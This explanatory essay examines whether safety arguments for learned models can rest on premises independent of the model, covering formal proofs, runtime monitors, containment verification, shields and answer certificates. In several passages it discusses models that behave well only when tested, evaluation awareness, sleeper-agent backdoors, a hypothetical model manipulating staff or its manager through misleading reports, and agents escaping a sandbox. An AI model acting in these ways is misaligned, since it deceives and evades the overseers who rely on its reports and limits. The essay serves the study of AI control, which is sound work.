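# Can safety arguments for learned models rest on premises justified independently of the model?

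## Safety arguments and what it means for a premise to be independent of the model

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that an automatic training process has adjusted, rather than from rules that people wrote. The language models behind chatbots and software agents are learned models of a kind called large neural networks, which turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition with billions of weights. During training, a program gives the network examples or tasks, scores its outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers specify how such a system learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how neural networks work.

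A developer can print every weight in a network and replay every multiplication behind an output. Researchers still call the weights opaque because this complete record yields no usable account of which rule the network follows or where that rule will stop holding. By contrast, if a payment program has a line of code that refuses any amount above a limit, a programmer can read the line and state what will happen for every amount, including amounts nobody has tried. *AI and World Models* (2026) contends that no comparable theory links a large network's inputs to its outputs, so a passed test shows only that the network passed that test. The paper also contends that future engineers will not supply such a theory, a much bolder claim that further research could overturn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) is more guarded, saying that interpretability, the study of what a network's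 internal activity means, has so far produced only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the abilities people care about.

### Safety arguments and safety cases

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning from stated premises to the claim that a system will not cause a specified harm. A safety case is a documented safety argument, with its evidence, for one system in one context. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes this definition as its starting point. Safety engineers usually require the system to be *acceptably* safe, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) does, so a case can succeed while some risk remains. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests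 keeping the probability of catastrophe below some threshold, such as 0.1% over the period of use. It groups the arguments for advanced AI under inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

Safety cases developed in industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, and they suited what those industries build. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern. Engineers first write a precise specification. They then list the ways each component could fail, show that the design deals with each, and deduce the safety of the whole from the safety of the parts. This pattern requires components that give the same output for the same input and whose workings somebody understands, and a large learned model meets neither requirement. Its developers discover many of its abilities after training, its behaviour shifts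 with the wording of a request, and its supplier may replace it without telling the firm that wrote the safety case.

Suppose that a firm lets a learned model pay its invoices. The model reads each invoice, judges whether it is genuine and due, and sends a request with a payee and an amount to a small conventional program, which holds the keys to the firm's bank account. At the end of each month the model also writes a report for the manager. The firm wants to establish two claims:

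- The model never pays out more than £10,000 in a day.
- Its monthly report does not mislead the manager.

The spending limit is a boundary property, meaning that it is defined over the actions that pass through a specified interface. Anyone who can count the money going out can check it. The claim about the report is a content property, which depends on what an output means. A report may contain only true sentences and still mislead, for instance by leaving out a large payment to an unknown supplier, and counting actions at the interface will not reveal the omission. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, build their method on this distinction. They aim to guarantee boundary properties, including those about irreversible financial actions, and exclude truthfulness and non-deception.

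### What a proof carries and what it cannot supply

Here is a safety argument for the spending limit. All money leaves through the payment program. The payment program never sends more than £10,000 in a day. Therefore the model never pays out more than £10,000 in a day.

The argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Suppose an employee then gives the model a company credit card. The argument is still valid, but the premise that the payment program is the only route is now false, so the conclusion may be false too.

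A formal proof is a valid argument in which every step is small enough for a machine to check. It is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom, a definition, a stated premise or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. Mathematicians and engineers write these proofs in a program called a proof assistant. Its core, the kernel, checks each step against the axioms and rules. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a report on one large formal proof, describes the guarantee as very strong but specific: the formally stated claim has a proof in the chosen axiom system.

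How can a finite list of lines cover every sequence of requests that a model might ever send? Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe the usual route, which is to find an invariant, a property true at the start and preserved by every step. Let $T$ be the total paid so far today, starting at 0, and let $a$ be the amount in the next request. The payment program follows one rule: if $a > 0$ and $T + a \le 10{,}000$, it pays $a$ and replaces $T$ with $T + a$; otherwise it refuses and leaves $T$ alone. The invariant is

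$$0 \le T \le 10{,}000.$$

The property holds at the start of the day, and if it holds before a request, it holds afterwards, whether the program pays or refuses. By induction, it holds after any number of requests. The proof assumes nothing about where $a$ came from, so it applies whether the model is clumsy, brilliant or malicious.

The proof leaves open whether $T$ matches the money that left the account. Without the condition $a > 0$, we can still prove that $T \le 10{,}000$. But a request for minus £5,000, which the bank ignores, would then lower $T$ to −5,000, and the program would approve a payment of £15,000. The firm would lose more than its limit even though the theorem about $T$ is still true, because $T$ would no longer match the amount paid out.

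Kang and Kim list four conditions that a proof of safety depends on but does not itself establish: the checker must accept only genuine proofs, the mathematical theory must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people meant by "safe", and the formal description must match the deployed system. All machine-checked mathematics relies on the first two conditions, and many people have examined them. The only way to find out whether a description matches a particular firm's servers is to compare it with them.

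The mismatch can be total. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a system that limits what software agents spend. Its developers proved a theorem about the integrity of the system's record-keeping, but later found that the theorem concerned a chain of records that none of their released code wrote. They called it "correct and vacuous", and nobody had noticed the problem across four releases.

So a proof passes on whatever confidence the premises deserve and adds none of its own. If the premises have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of being true and the conclusion $C$ follows from them, then

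$$P(C) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If we are 99% confident in each of a valid argument's five premises, we can be at least 95% confident in its conclusion. If we are only 50% confident in one of them, that minimum falls to 46%, however carefully a machine has checked the steps from the premises to the conclusion.

### Strong and weak independence

A premise is strongly independent of the model if its justification would hold whatever the model had learned. It is weakly independent if its justification relies on facts about the model, such as its weights or test results, but not on an interpretation of the model's internals. Premises that need such an interpretation are not independent in either sense.

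The substitution test is a practical way to tell whether a premise is strongly independent. A premise passes if the reason for it would still hold after the model was replaced with the worst one that fits the same interface. Moon and Varshney apply the same idea to whole proofs. In their formal description of an agent, the model is a procedure with no body, and the proof must hold for every value the procedure could return. Verification engineers call this "havoc". The substitution test can be applied to one premise at a time, including premises that nobody will ever formalise.

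Which model counts as the worst depends on the claim. For the spending limit, the worst model sends whatever requests would break the limit, while for the report it writes the most convincing misleading document anyone could write. The worst case depends just as much on the interface. A model that can only fill in a payee and an amount has few options even in the worst case. If it can type commands into the firm's computers, the worst case includes everything a command can do, and Moon and Varshney accept that their guarantee is weak for an interface this wide.

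The test applies to the reason for accepting a premise, not to whether the premise is true. Suppose the model will never request more than £10,000 in a day, and the firm believes this because six months have passed without a breach. The belief is true, but it fails the test because the firm would lose its reason for holding it if the model changed. Conversely, suppose an auditor overlooks an old account and certifies that the payment program is the only route to the bank. The premise is false, but it passes the test because the auditor's reason does not depend on the model. An argument with independent premises is therefore protected against surprises from the model, but it can still fail because of ordinary mistakes about other things.

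How independent a premise is can depend on how it is justified. "No single request exceeds £10,000" is weakly independent if the evidence is a log of past requests, but strongly independent if the request form cannot hold a larger number.

### Six grounds for a premise

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sorts technical evidence by whether it comes from a model's outputs (behavioural), its internals (cognitive) or its training (developmental). To assess whether a premise is independent of the model, we also need to divide the evidence from internals into calculations with the weights and interpretations of what they mean, and to add two grounds from outside the model.

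| Ground | Premise in the invoice example | Reason for accepting it | If the worst model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and fixed software | The payment program refuses any request that would take the day's total past £10,000 | A proof about the program's code | The reason survives |
| The world | The bank acts only on orders from the payment program | The bank's contract and an audit of its access keys | The reason survives if the model cannot alter the arrangement |
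| The training procedure | Developers rewarded accurate reports during training | Training code and logs | The reason survives, but supports no conclusion about reports |
| Observed behaviour | Reviewers found nothing misleading in 2,000 trial reports | The reviewers' results | The reason fails; weakly independent |
| Weights read mechanically | For every invoice under £500, the network requests at most £600 | Bounds calculated from the weights | The reason fails; weakly independent |
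| Interpretation of internals | No plan to mislead is active while the model writes its report | Researchers' reading of internal activity | The reason fails; not independent |

A premise about software is independent of the model only while the software stays fixed. If the model has permission to edit a payment program, a proof about an earlier version is no reason to trust the current one.

A premise about people the model can communicate with is partly a premise about the model. The premise that the bank honours only one access key is about the bank alone, but the premise that no employee will give the model a second key also depends on what the model does. The firm may accept the second premise because no employee has a motive to hand over a key, but the worst model can create a motive by sending employees a persuasive message.

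The training row separates a fact about training from the use that safety arguments make of it. "Developers rewarded accurate reports" is strongly independent, because the logs would be the same whatever the network had learned. But to conclude anything about the reports, the firm must also assume that a model rewarded for accurate reports keeps writing them, and that premise is not independent of the model. In the sleeper agents study, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt set the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can be unsafe even when the record of its safety training is correct, though it does not measure how often training goes wrong by itself, because the researchers planted the behaviour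 deliberately.

Tests and calculated bounds are both weakly independent, since both must be redone for a new model. The 2,000 trial reports cover only 2,000 cases, whereas the bound on payments, if somebody can compute it, covers every invoice in the stated range, including those no tester thought of.

The interpretive premise requires someone to decide first that a pattern of internal activity counts as a plan to mislead. Such readings can work well, and Barez and colleagues note that later researchers could predict almost perfectly, from internal activity alone, when the hidden behaviour in the sleeper agents study was about to appear. They also stress that detecting a representation of deception is different from removing the behaviour, and that the widespread assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer remains largely untested.

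### Why anyone wants independence

A test result supports a claim about ordinary use only if the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test. For most machines nobody needs to state this premise, because being tested does not change how they behave. But a capable model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Wasil and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two models that produce identical outputs under supervision. One follows its developer's instructions, while the other follows them only when it infers that somebody is checking. No number of supervised tests can distinguish them. In the invoice example, the second model writes honest reports throughout the trial period and slants them once the reviewers stop checking.

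Current language models can often tell evaluations from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. This matters because, as Li and colleagues point out, evaluations are the primary evidence in the industry's safety cases. The experiment did not test whether models raise the question unprompted or act on the answer.

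The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) relies on causal evidence from an experiment in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo altered a model's written reasoning. Suppressing thoughts about being in a test increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting such thoughts reduced it. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, found that one open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, then went ahead with the dangerous task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites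 work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such thoughts had little or no effect on the answers.

This record shows that "the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it" is a substantive premise that the tests themselves cannot establish, though it does not show that today's models routinely deceive their testers. Some weakly independent evidence depends less on this premise than the rest. For example, when engineers calculate a bound from the weights without running the model, the model has no opportunity to behave differently.

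### The case for each answer

The case for resting safety arguments on independent premises starts from the fact that the harms people fear most from software agents, such as unauthorised payments, deleted databases and stolen files, are actions that must pass through an interface. If engineers build that interface as ordinary code, keep it narrow and prove that the code enforces the limits, the result holds for any model behind it. Moon and Varshney proved this for a small working agent framework, and they compare the approach to reactor control rods that drop by gravity when active control is lost. A more capable model is no better at getting past such a limit at the interface itself, whereas evidence from tests becomes harder to trust as models improve. The approach can also protect some of the information a model provides. A conventional program could copy the figures in the monthly report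 straight from the bank's ledger, so the model could not influence them, and where an answer comes with a proof, a checker can confirm it without trusting whatever produced it. Such premises may still be false, but people can audit and repair them with methods engineers have used for decades.

Someone who answers no can accept all of this and reply that it leaves out most of what matters. Premises that hold for every model behind an interface can support only conclusions that hold for every model behind it. If the interface allows free text, some possible model behind it writes a misleading report, so such premises cannot establish that this one does not. Only facts about this particular model could establish that, and each kind of fact needs a further premise about how training generalises, how tests carry over or what internal activity means. Those further premises fail the substitution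 test. Even the spending limit guarantees less than the firm would like, because the worst model can keep within it every day and still send a fraudster £3.65 million a year. Narrowing the interface until it permits nothing harmful would also remove the judgement the firm wanted from a learned model. Formal methods that analyse the network itself might establish more, but they are unproven at scale, and AISI lists their practicality for frontier models among the questions on which researchers disagree widely.

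## Proofs about the software around the model

Strongly independent premises are easiest to find in fixed software, because its code stays the same when the model behind it changes, and engineers can prove theorems about code. In the invoice example, the payment program acts as a monitor that sees each request before any money moves and can refuse it. Long before learned models were a concern, computer security researchers asked how much a monitor can guarantee when nothing is known about what is sending the requests, because people wanted to run programs that strangers had written.

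### Which limits a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating system file access controls work this way. By definition, such a mechanism has access only to the steps so far. It cannot read the program's code, predict its next move or take into account what it might have done in other circumstances. A learned model can replace the monitored program without changing the theory, so the theory's guarantees pass the substitution test.

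Schneider treats one run of the program as a sequence of steps $\sigma$. He shows that a monitor can enforce a policy only if some test $p$ on runs meets three conditions:

1. The policy holds exactly when every run passes $p$, with each run judged by itself.
2. If a finite run $\tau$ fails, every continuation of it fails too: $\neg p(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg p(\tau\sigma)$.
3. If a run fails, it has already failed after some finite number of steps.

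Policies of this kind are called safety properties in a technical sense. They require that some "bad thing" never happens, and any violation occurs at an identifiable step.

The rule "the day's running total never exceeds £10,000" meets all three conditions. The rule "the total is at most £10,000 when the day ends" fails the second condition if suppliers can send refunds, because an afternoon refund could bring the total back under the limit after a morning breach. The program might stop before the refund arrives, so a monitor has to enforce the stricter first rule.

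The requirement "the model eventually pays every genuine invoice" fails the third condition, because however long an invoice has gone unpaid, the model could still pay it later. Adding a 30-day deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it. Schneider points out that time keeps passing after a monitor halts a program, so halting the model would not prevent a missed deadline.

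Confidentiality fails the first condition. Whether a report leaks the firm's salary figures depends partly on what the report would have contained if the salaries had been different, and no single run contains that information. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule. In Schneider's example, the monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program opens a file, and then blocks all outgoing messages. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

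The result sets an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce if it can only halt a program. Later researchers proved that monitors that can also insert steps of their own can enforce somewhat more. But a firm that relies on a halting monitor can only stop the model from doing certain things, not make it do its job. Even to enforce safety properties, the monitor must be able to stop the program and observe every relevant step, and the program must be unable to alter the monitor.

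### Proof by invariant

To prove that a monitor enforces a limit, engineers usually look for an invariant, as in the earlier proof of the spending limit. Take the payment program in its barest form. It keeps a record $s$ of the amount spent today, starting at 0, and accepts any integer $a$ as a request. If $s + a \le 10{,}000$, it pays and adds $a$ to $s$; otherwise it refuses and leaves $s$ alone. By the same induction as before, $s \le 10{,}000$ after any sequence of requests. Requests for 6,000, 5,000, 4,000 and 1 leave the record at 6,000, 6,000, 10,000 and 10,000. The model may choose each request after studying every earlier reply, and the proof still goes through, because the argument for one step already covers every integer. (Negative requests can still pull the record away from the money actually lost.)

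Real programs are seldom written in the same form as their specification. Suppose the programmer also stores the remaining allowance $r$, starting at 10,000, and pays when $a \le r$, adding $a$ to $s$ and subtracting it from $r$. The record still never passes 10,000, but the old proof breaks down. It has to cover every state in which $s \le 10{,}000$, and one of these is $s = 9{,}000$ with $r = 5{,}000$, where the program would approve a payment of 5,000. The program never reaches that state, and a proof has to include the reason. The invariant that works is

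$$s + r = 10{,}000 \quad \text{and} \quad r \ge 0.$$

Every step preserves the stronger invariant, which implies the limit. Finding this invariant, which engineers call "strengthening the invariant," is often the hard part of the proof.

### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney extend this reasoning from one rule to the whole framework around a software agent, meaning the program that takes the model's requests and carries them out. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the model by a procedure that may return any value of the type "action". They describe both the specification and the program as labelled transition systems. Each is a tuple

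$$\mathcal{T} = (S, A, E, s^0, \rightarrow)$$

with a set of states $S$, a set $A$ of actions the model can request, a set $E$ of boundary events, a starting state $s^0$ and a set of permitted steps. The notation $s \xrightarrow{a/e} s'$ means that when the model requests $a$ in state $s$, the system may emit the event $e$ and move to $s'$. Every state must have at least one step for every action, so the model cannot make a request that the description leaves out. A refused request produces an event with no effect.

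A policy $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ is a condition on a single step. For the invoice firm, it could be "if $e$ is a payment of $a$, then $s + a \le 10{,}000$". Because the policy includes the event $e$, the policy restricts what the software does as well as what the software records.

The method uses two such systems with the same set of actions. The abstract model $M$ is the specification, and the concrete model $I$ describes how the program operates. Moon and Varshney say that $I$ refines $M$ if there is a relation between their states, and another between their events, such that:

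- **R1.** The starting states are related.
- **R2.** Whenever two states are related and $I$ takes a step on an action $a$, $M$ can take a step on the same $a$, with a related event and related new states.
- **R3.** If the step of $M$ satisfies its policy $\Pi_M$, the matching step of $I$ satisfies its policy $\Pi_I$.

In the payment example, $M$ is the simple rule, with one number $s_M$, and $I$ is the programmer's version, with $s$ and $r$. We relate their states when $s_M = s$, $s + r = 10{,}000$ and $r \ge 0$. $I$ pays when $a \le r$. For related states, this is equivalent to $M$'s test, $s_M + a \le 10{,}000$, so both pay or both refuse, and their new states are again related.

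Theorem 3.2, the main result, has two assumptions:

- **A1.** Every step of $M$ satisfies $\Pi_M$, for every possible sequence of actions.
- **A2.** $I$ refines $M$.

It follows that every step of $I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$, whatever chooses the actions. The proof runs as follows.

1. Take any model, and any run of $I$ that it can produce. Call its actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$
2. By R1, $I$ and $M$ start in related states.
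3. If they are in related states after $i$ steps, R2 supplies a step of $M$ on the same action $a_i$ that leaves them in related states again. By induction, this builds a complete run of $M$ with exactly the model's actions.
4. A1 covers every sequence of actions, including this one, so each step of the run of $M$ satisfies $\Pi_M$.
5. By R3, each matching step of $I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$.

The model appears only in the first line, and the proof assumes nothing about it except that its requests belong to $A$. The model may base each request on the entire history so far, and it may choose at random, since the proof applies separately to each possible outcome of the random choices. The theorem is short because most of the work is in proving its assumptions. Dafny checks A1 through an invariant, with one lemma for the starting state and another for a single step, and checks A2 in much the same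 way.

The theorem is about a description of the software, so Moon and Varshney add a corollary about the deployed system: if every external effect of that system is represented by some event in $I$, then every such effect obeys $\Pi_I$. They call this condition effect exclusivity, and no proof checker can confirm that it holds.

This condition belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be correct for the conclusion to hold of the deployed system. It also contains the policy, the relations between the two descriptions, Dafny's checker and compiler, and the small pieces of code that turn the model's raw output into a typed action. It does not contain the model, its prompts or its training. All of these premises can pass the substitution test, but the code that reads raw output needs care because the worst model would write whatever text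 triggers a bug in it. A good record on ordinary text is therefore not a strongly independent reason to trust that code.

### A trial, and a specification that checked nothing

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework. They verified the loop that passes control from one stage of a task to the next, for an interface with four types of action. The policy let the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. The four runs covered two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. When the researchers gave the compiled program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only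 the permitted ones.

At this size, checking takes few resources. It is still unclear whether the method can handle commercial frameworks, which may have dozens of action types and more complicated logic. Moon and Varshney describe this as the engineering test the method has yet to pass.

A language model can safely write a proof, because Dafny rejects an invalid one. Delegating the specification is riskier, because a bad specification can still have a valid proof. The researchers therefore put each specification through three checks. Dafny had to parse it, reject nearly empty replacements for the invariant and proofs, and reject a proof file in which the researchers had planted a plausible mistake. They also compared language models that could see the framework's code while writing the safety property with models that could not, because a model that sees the code may simply describe what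 it already does.

One specification passed all three gates even though it checked nothing. The document workflow was supposed to read only approved documents, but the standard template had fields for tool calls and approved tools and none for documents. The language model that could not see the code treated each document as a tool call, so it still proved that the workflow read only approved documents. The language model that could see the code recognised that documents were not tool calls and left the tool-call record empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true only because there were no recorded tool calls, and no rule covered the documents. The gates did not detect this because they tested a different part of the proof.

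This is the same kind of failure as the "correct and vacuous" theorem in the spending-limit system described earlier, and here it got past checks meant to catch empty specifications. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each record a rule refers to can contain something. That would catch this mistake, but it would not show that the rule is the one people wanted. If another learned model writes the specification, the proof is independent of the model being contained, but somebody still needs a reason to trust the specification.

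### When refusing is not safe: shields and Simplex

When the payment program refuses a request, the money stays in the account. Many machines have no equally harmless way to refuse a command. If a car is heading for a cliff, a monitor has to slow it well before the edge, because at the last moment the car can no longer stop in time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a program called a shield to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a specification and a simplified description of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the description allows and the shield tries to keep the system safe forever.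 Solving this game gives the set $W$ of states from which the shield can always keep the system safe. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in $W$.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres and bring the tank to the edge of overflowing. It applies this rule to any learner, at any stage of training. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the description would make a violation possible. A vaguer description fits more environments, so the shield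 has to block more actions.

Unlike the payment limit, a shield therefore needs a world model as a premise. A world model is a formal description of the system's surroundings that engineers use to derive what the system's outputs will cause. The guarantee no longer applies if the surroundings depart from this description, because the construction counts any departure as a win for the shield. If water flowed in at 3 litres a second, for example, the tank could overflow without contradicting the theorem. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the description automatically and computes the shield once, before training, assuming worst-case behaviour from any adversary. Its demonstrations use small grid worlds that are themselves programs, so an exact description is available, whereas no exact description exists for a real tank or road.

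The Simplex architecture deals with unsafe refusals by keeping a second controller ready. A complex, unverified controller runs the machine while a decision module monitors it and can switch to a simple controller that engineers have verified. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to help factories that kept outdated software because they feared a faulty upgrade would halt production. The usual protection, having several computers vote, does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the improvement is lost. If they upgrade the majority, the upgraded computers outvote the rest even when the upgrade is faulty. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied Simplex to a semiconductor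 manufacturing process.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the complex controller is a neural network. A decision module switches to a simple controller when the network's next action would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the simple controller could no longer guarantee safety. The system can therefore accept commands of unknown quality as long as the simple controller can still keep it safe. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller is based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years.

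*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the complex controller can be anything, including a human pilot. What must be proved concerns the monitor, the switch and the backup. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof about the backup with checks while the system runs. Their safety proof uses no internal information about either controller. In a case study on collisions between F-16 aircraft, the planes provably avoided crashes even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

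Like the payment program, these designs are vulnerable to failures in the platform they run on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and the decision module stops as a result, the guarantee no longer holds. Sha therefore says engineers must verify, among other things, that the simple components are protected from the complex ones.

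### Four objections

**Effects outside the interface.** Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, including those deep in the system. The routes that containment verification leaves out include direct network access, bugs in the programming language's own software and flaws in the operating system. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Testing cannot show that every route has been found because, as Kang and Kim argue, "no exploit exists" is a claim about every possible attack, which only a proof can settle. The environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 had passed its tests.

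Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from such gaps. They also reply that a mismatch between specification and system is an engineering fault, which people can trace and repair, and that a more capable model does not make the mismatch any larger. This is true of the mismatch but not of the danger from it. The probability of a breach is roughly

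$$P(\text{a gap exists}) \times P(\text{the model finds and uses it, given that it exists}).$$

A better model raises the second factor but does not change the first. A firm whose systems have survived weak models for years has learned little about the first factor. The firm would be wise to set the second to 1, as the substitution test in effect requires.

Moon and Varshney conclude that framework designers should keep interfaces narrow, because the guarantee is so weak for an agent that can type commands. In their words, "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." This is good advice for an agent that pays invoices, but it is much harder to follow for one that writes and runs software, because general commands make that agent useful.

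**Harm through permitted actions.** The daily payment to a fraudster never breaks the spending limit. Moon and Varshney count cases like this as a gap between the policy and what people intended, and say that an explicit policy at least lets outsiders see the choice and dispute it. Some of these gaps can be closed. If the payment program pays only suppliers on a list that the model cannot edit, it won't pay an unknown fraudster. But the list can't show whether a listed supplier delivered the goods on today's invoice.

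Containment verification doesn't cover content properties, so Moon and Varshney suggest combining it with methods that examine the model's outputs. They hope for a theorem that would join their guarantee to statistical ones. The combined guarantee would be only weakly independent of the model, because its statistical part would rest on evidence about that particular model. A model can also bypass a boundary property through content that influences people. For example, if a misleading report leads the manager to raise the limit to £50,000, the software will correctly enforce the new limit.

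## Checking each answer instead of the model

The payment program limits what the model can do, but it gives the firm no reason to believe the model's answers. For some questions, the model can attach a certificate to its answer. A certificate is data that lets a small program, called a checker, confirm that the answer is correct. People can read and verify the checker, so nobody has to trust the model. The safety argument needs the checker to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, whatever produced it.

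### A certificate for a greatest common divisor

Suppose somebody asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both. The model answers 53 and attaches the equation

$$53 = 212 - 159.$$

The checker confirms the subtraction and then divides both numbers by 53. It accepts the answer because 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.

The two divisions show that 53 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, and so cannot exceed 53. The same reasoning works for any positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$. The model sends a positive answer $y$ and two integers $u$ and $v$, and the checker accepts only if $y = ua + vb$ and $y$ divides both $a$ and $b$.

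An adversarial model could answer 51, but 212 divided by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. It could instead answer 1, which divides both numbers, but it would then have to supply integers $u$ and $v$ with $212u + 159v = 1$. The left side is always a multiple of 53, so no such integers exist and no model can supply them, however capable it is.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and notes that the checker needs only two multiplications, an addition and two remainder calculations. The argument for trusting an accepted answer passes the substitution test because none of its premises are about the model. It relies on the checker's code, the machine that runs the code and a theorem about divisors.

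The worst model can still fail to give an acceptable answer. Kang and Kim prove more generally that when a model proposes candidates and a sound checker tests them, any candidate that passes is correct, but if none passes, the search may only have stopped too early.

### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no certificate short enough to read, but a verifier can still test them with an interactive proof. The verifier questions a prover and makes random choices that the prover cannot predict.

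In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman checks a camera-equipped model's claim that the two balls she is holding differ in colour. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the model can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, the picture is the same either way, so any model has a 1/2 chance of being right in each round. The probability of 20 correct answers in a row is then $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million.

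Amit and colleagues state the two guarantees as follows. Let $V$ be the verifier and $F^*(x)$ the correct answer to a question $x$.

- **Completeness.** There is an honest prover $P^*$ such that, for every $x$, $\Pr[V \text{ accepts } F^*(x) \text{ from } P^*] = 1$.
- **Soundness.** For every prover $P$, every $x$ and every wrong answer $y$, $\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ from } P] \le s$.

The number $s$ is the soundness error, which is 0 for the divisor checker and $2^{-20}$ for the balls. Soundness holds even against provers that have unlimited computing power and have read the verifier's code, provided they cannot see the random choices in advance. A model that could see the coin would pass every round, so keeping the coin hidden is part of the trusted base.

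Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, but the honest prover may need an impractical amount of time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies *doubly-efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in time nearly proportional to the length of the question. The paper also considers a weaker kind of protocol that is sound only against provers with limited computing time. A safety argument that uses one needs the further premise that no real model can carry out some very hard calculation.

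*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tests language model agents with such protocols, and in one tier of tasks the soundness error is below $2^{-23}$, about one in eight million. The prover often has to do more computation than the verifier. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) presents a protocol for certifying that a logical formula has no solution. On formulas with up to 250 variables, its verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional proof checker, while the provers needed about 150 times the effort of an ordinary solver.

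*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that an auditor can use the same approach to check a developer's claims about a model. Suppose a developer claims its model answers 80% of customers' questions correctly. The auditor collects a few thousand fresh questions, the developer scores the model's answer to each, and the auditor rescores a random few. To shift the average by two percentage points, the developer must falsify at least 2% of the scores, and 150 random rechecks would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The auditor still has to collect the full sample, and the method assumes that nobody changes the model during the audit. The result is weakly independent, since it is an average for one model but the auditor can confirm it without trusting the developer.

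### Training a model to prove its answers

A sound verifier is of little use if the model cannot produce certificates. Amit and colleagues call a model $\beta$-self-proving if, on questions drawn from a given distribution, it gives an answer and gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least $\beta$. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, such a model is correct on that distribution with probability at least $\beta - s$.

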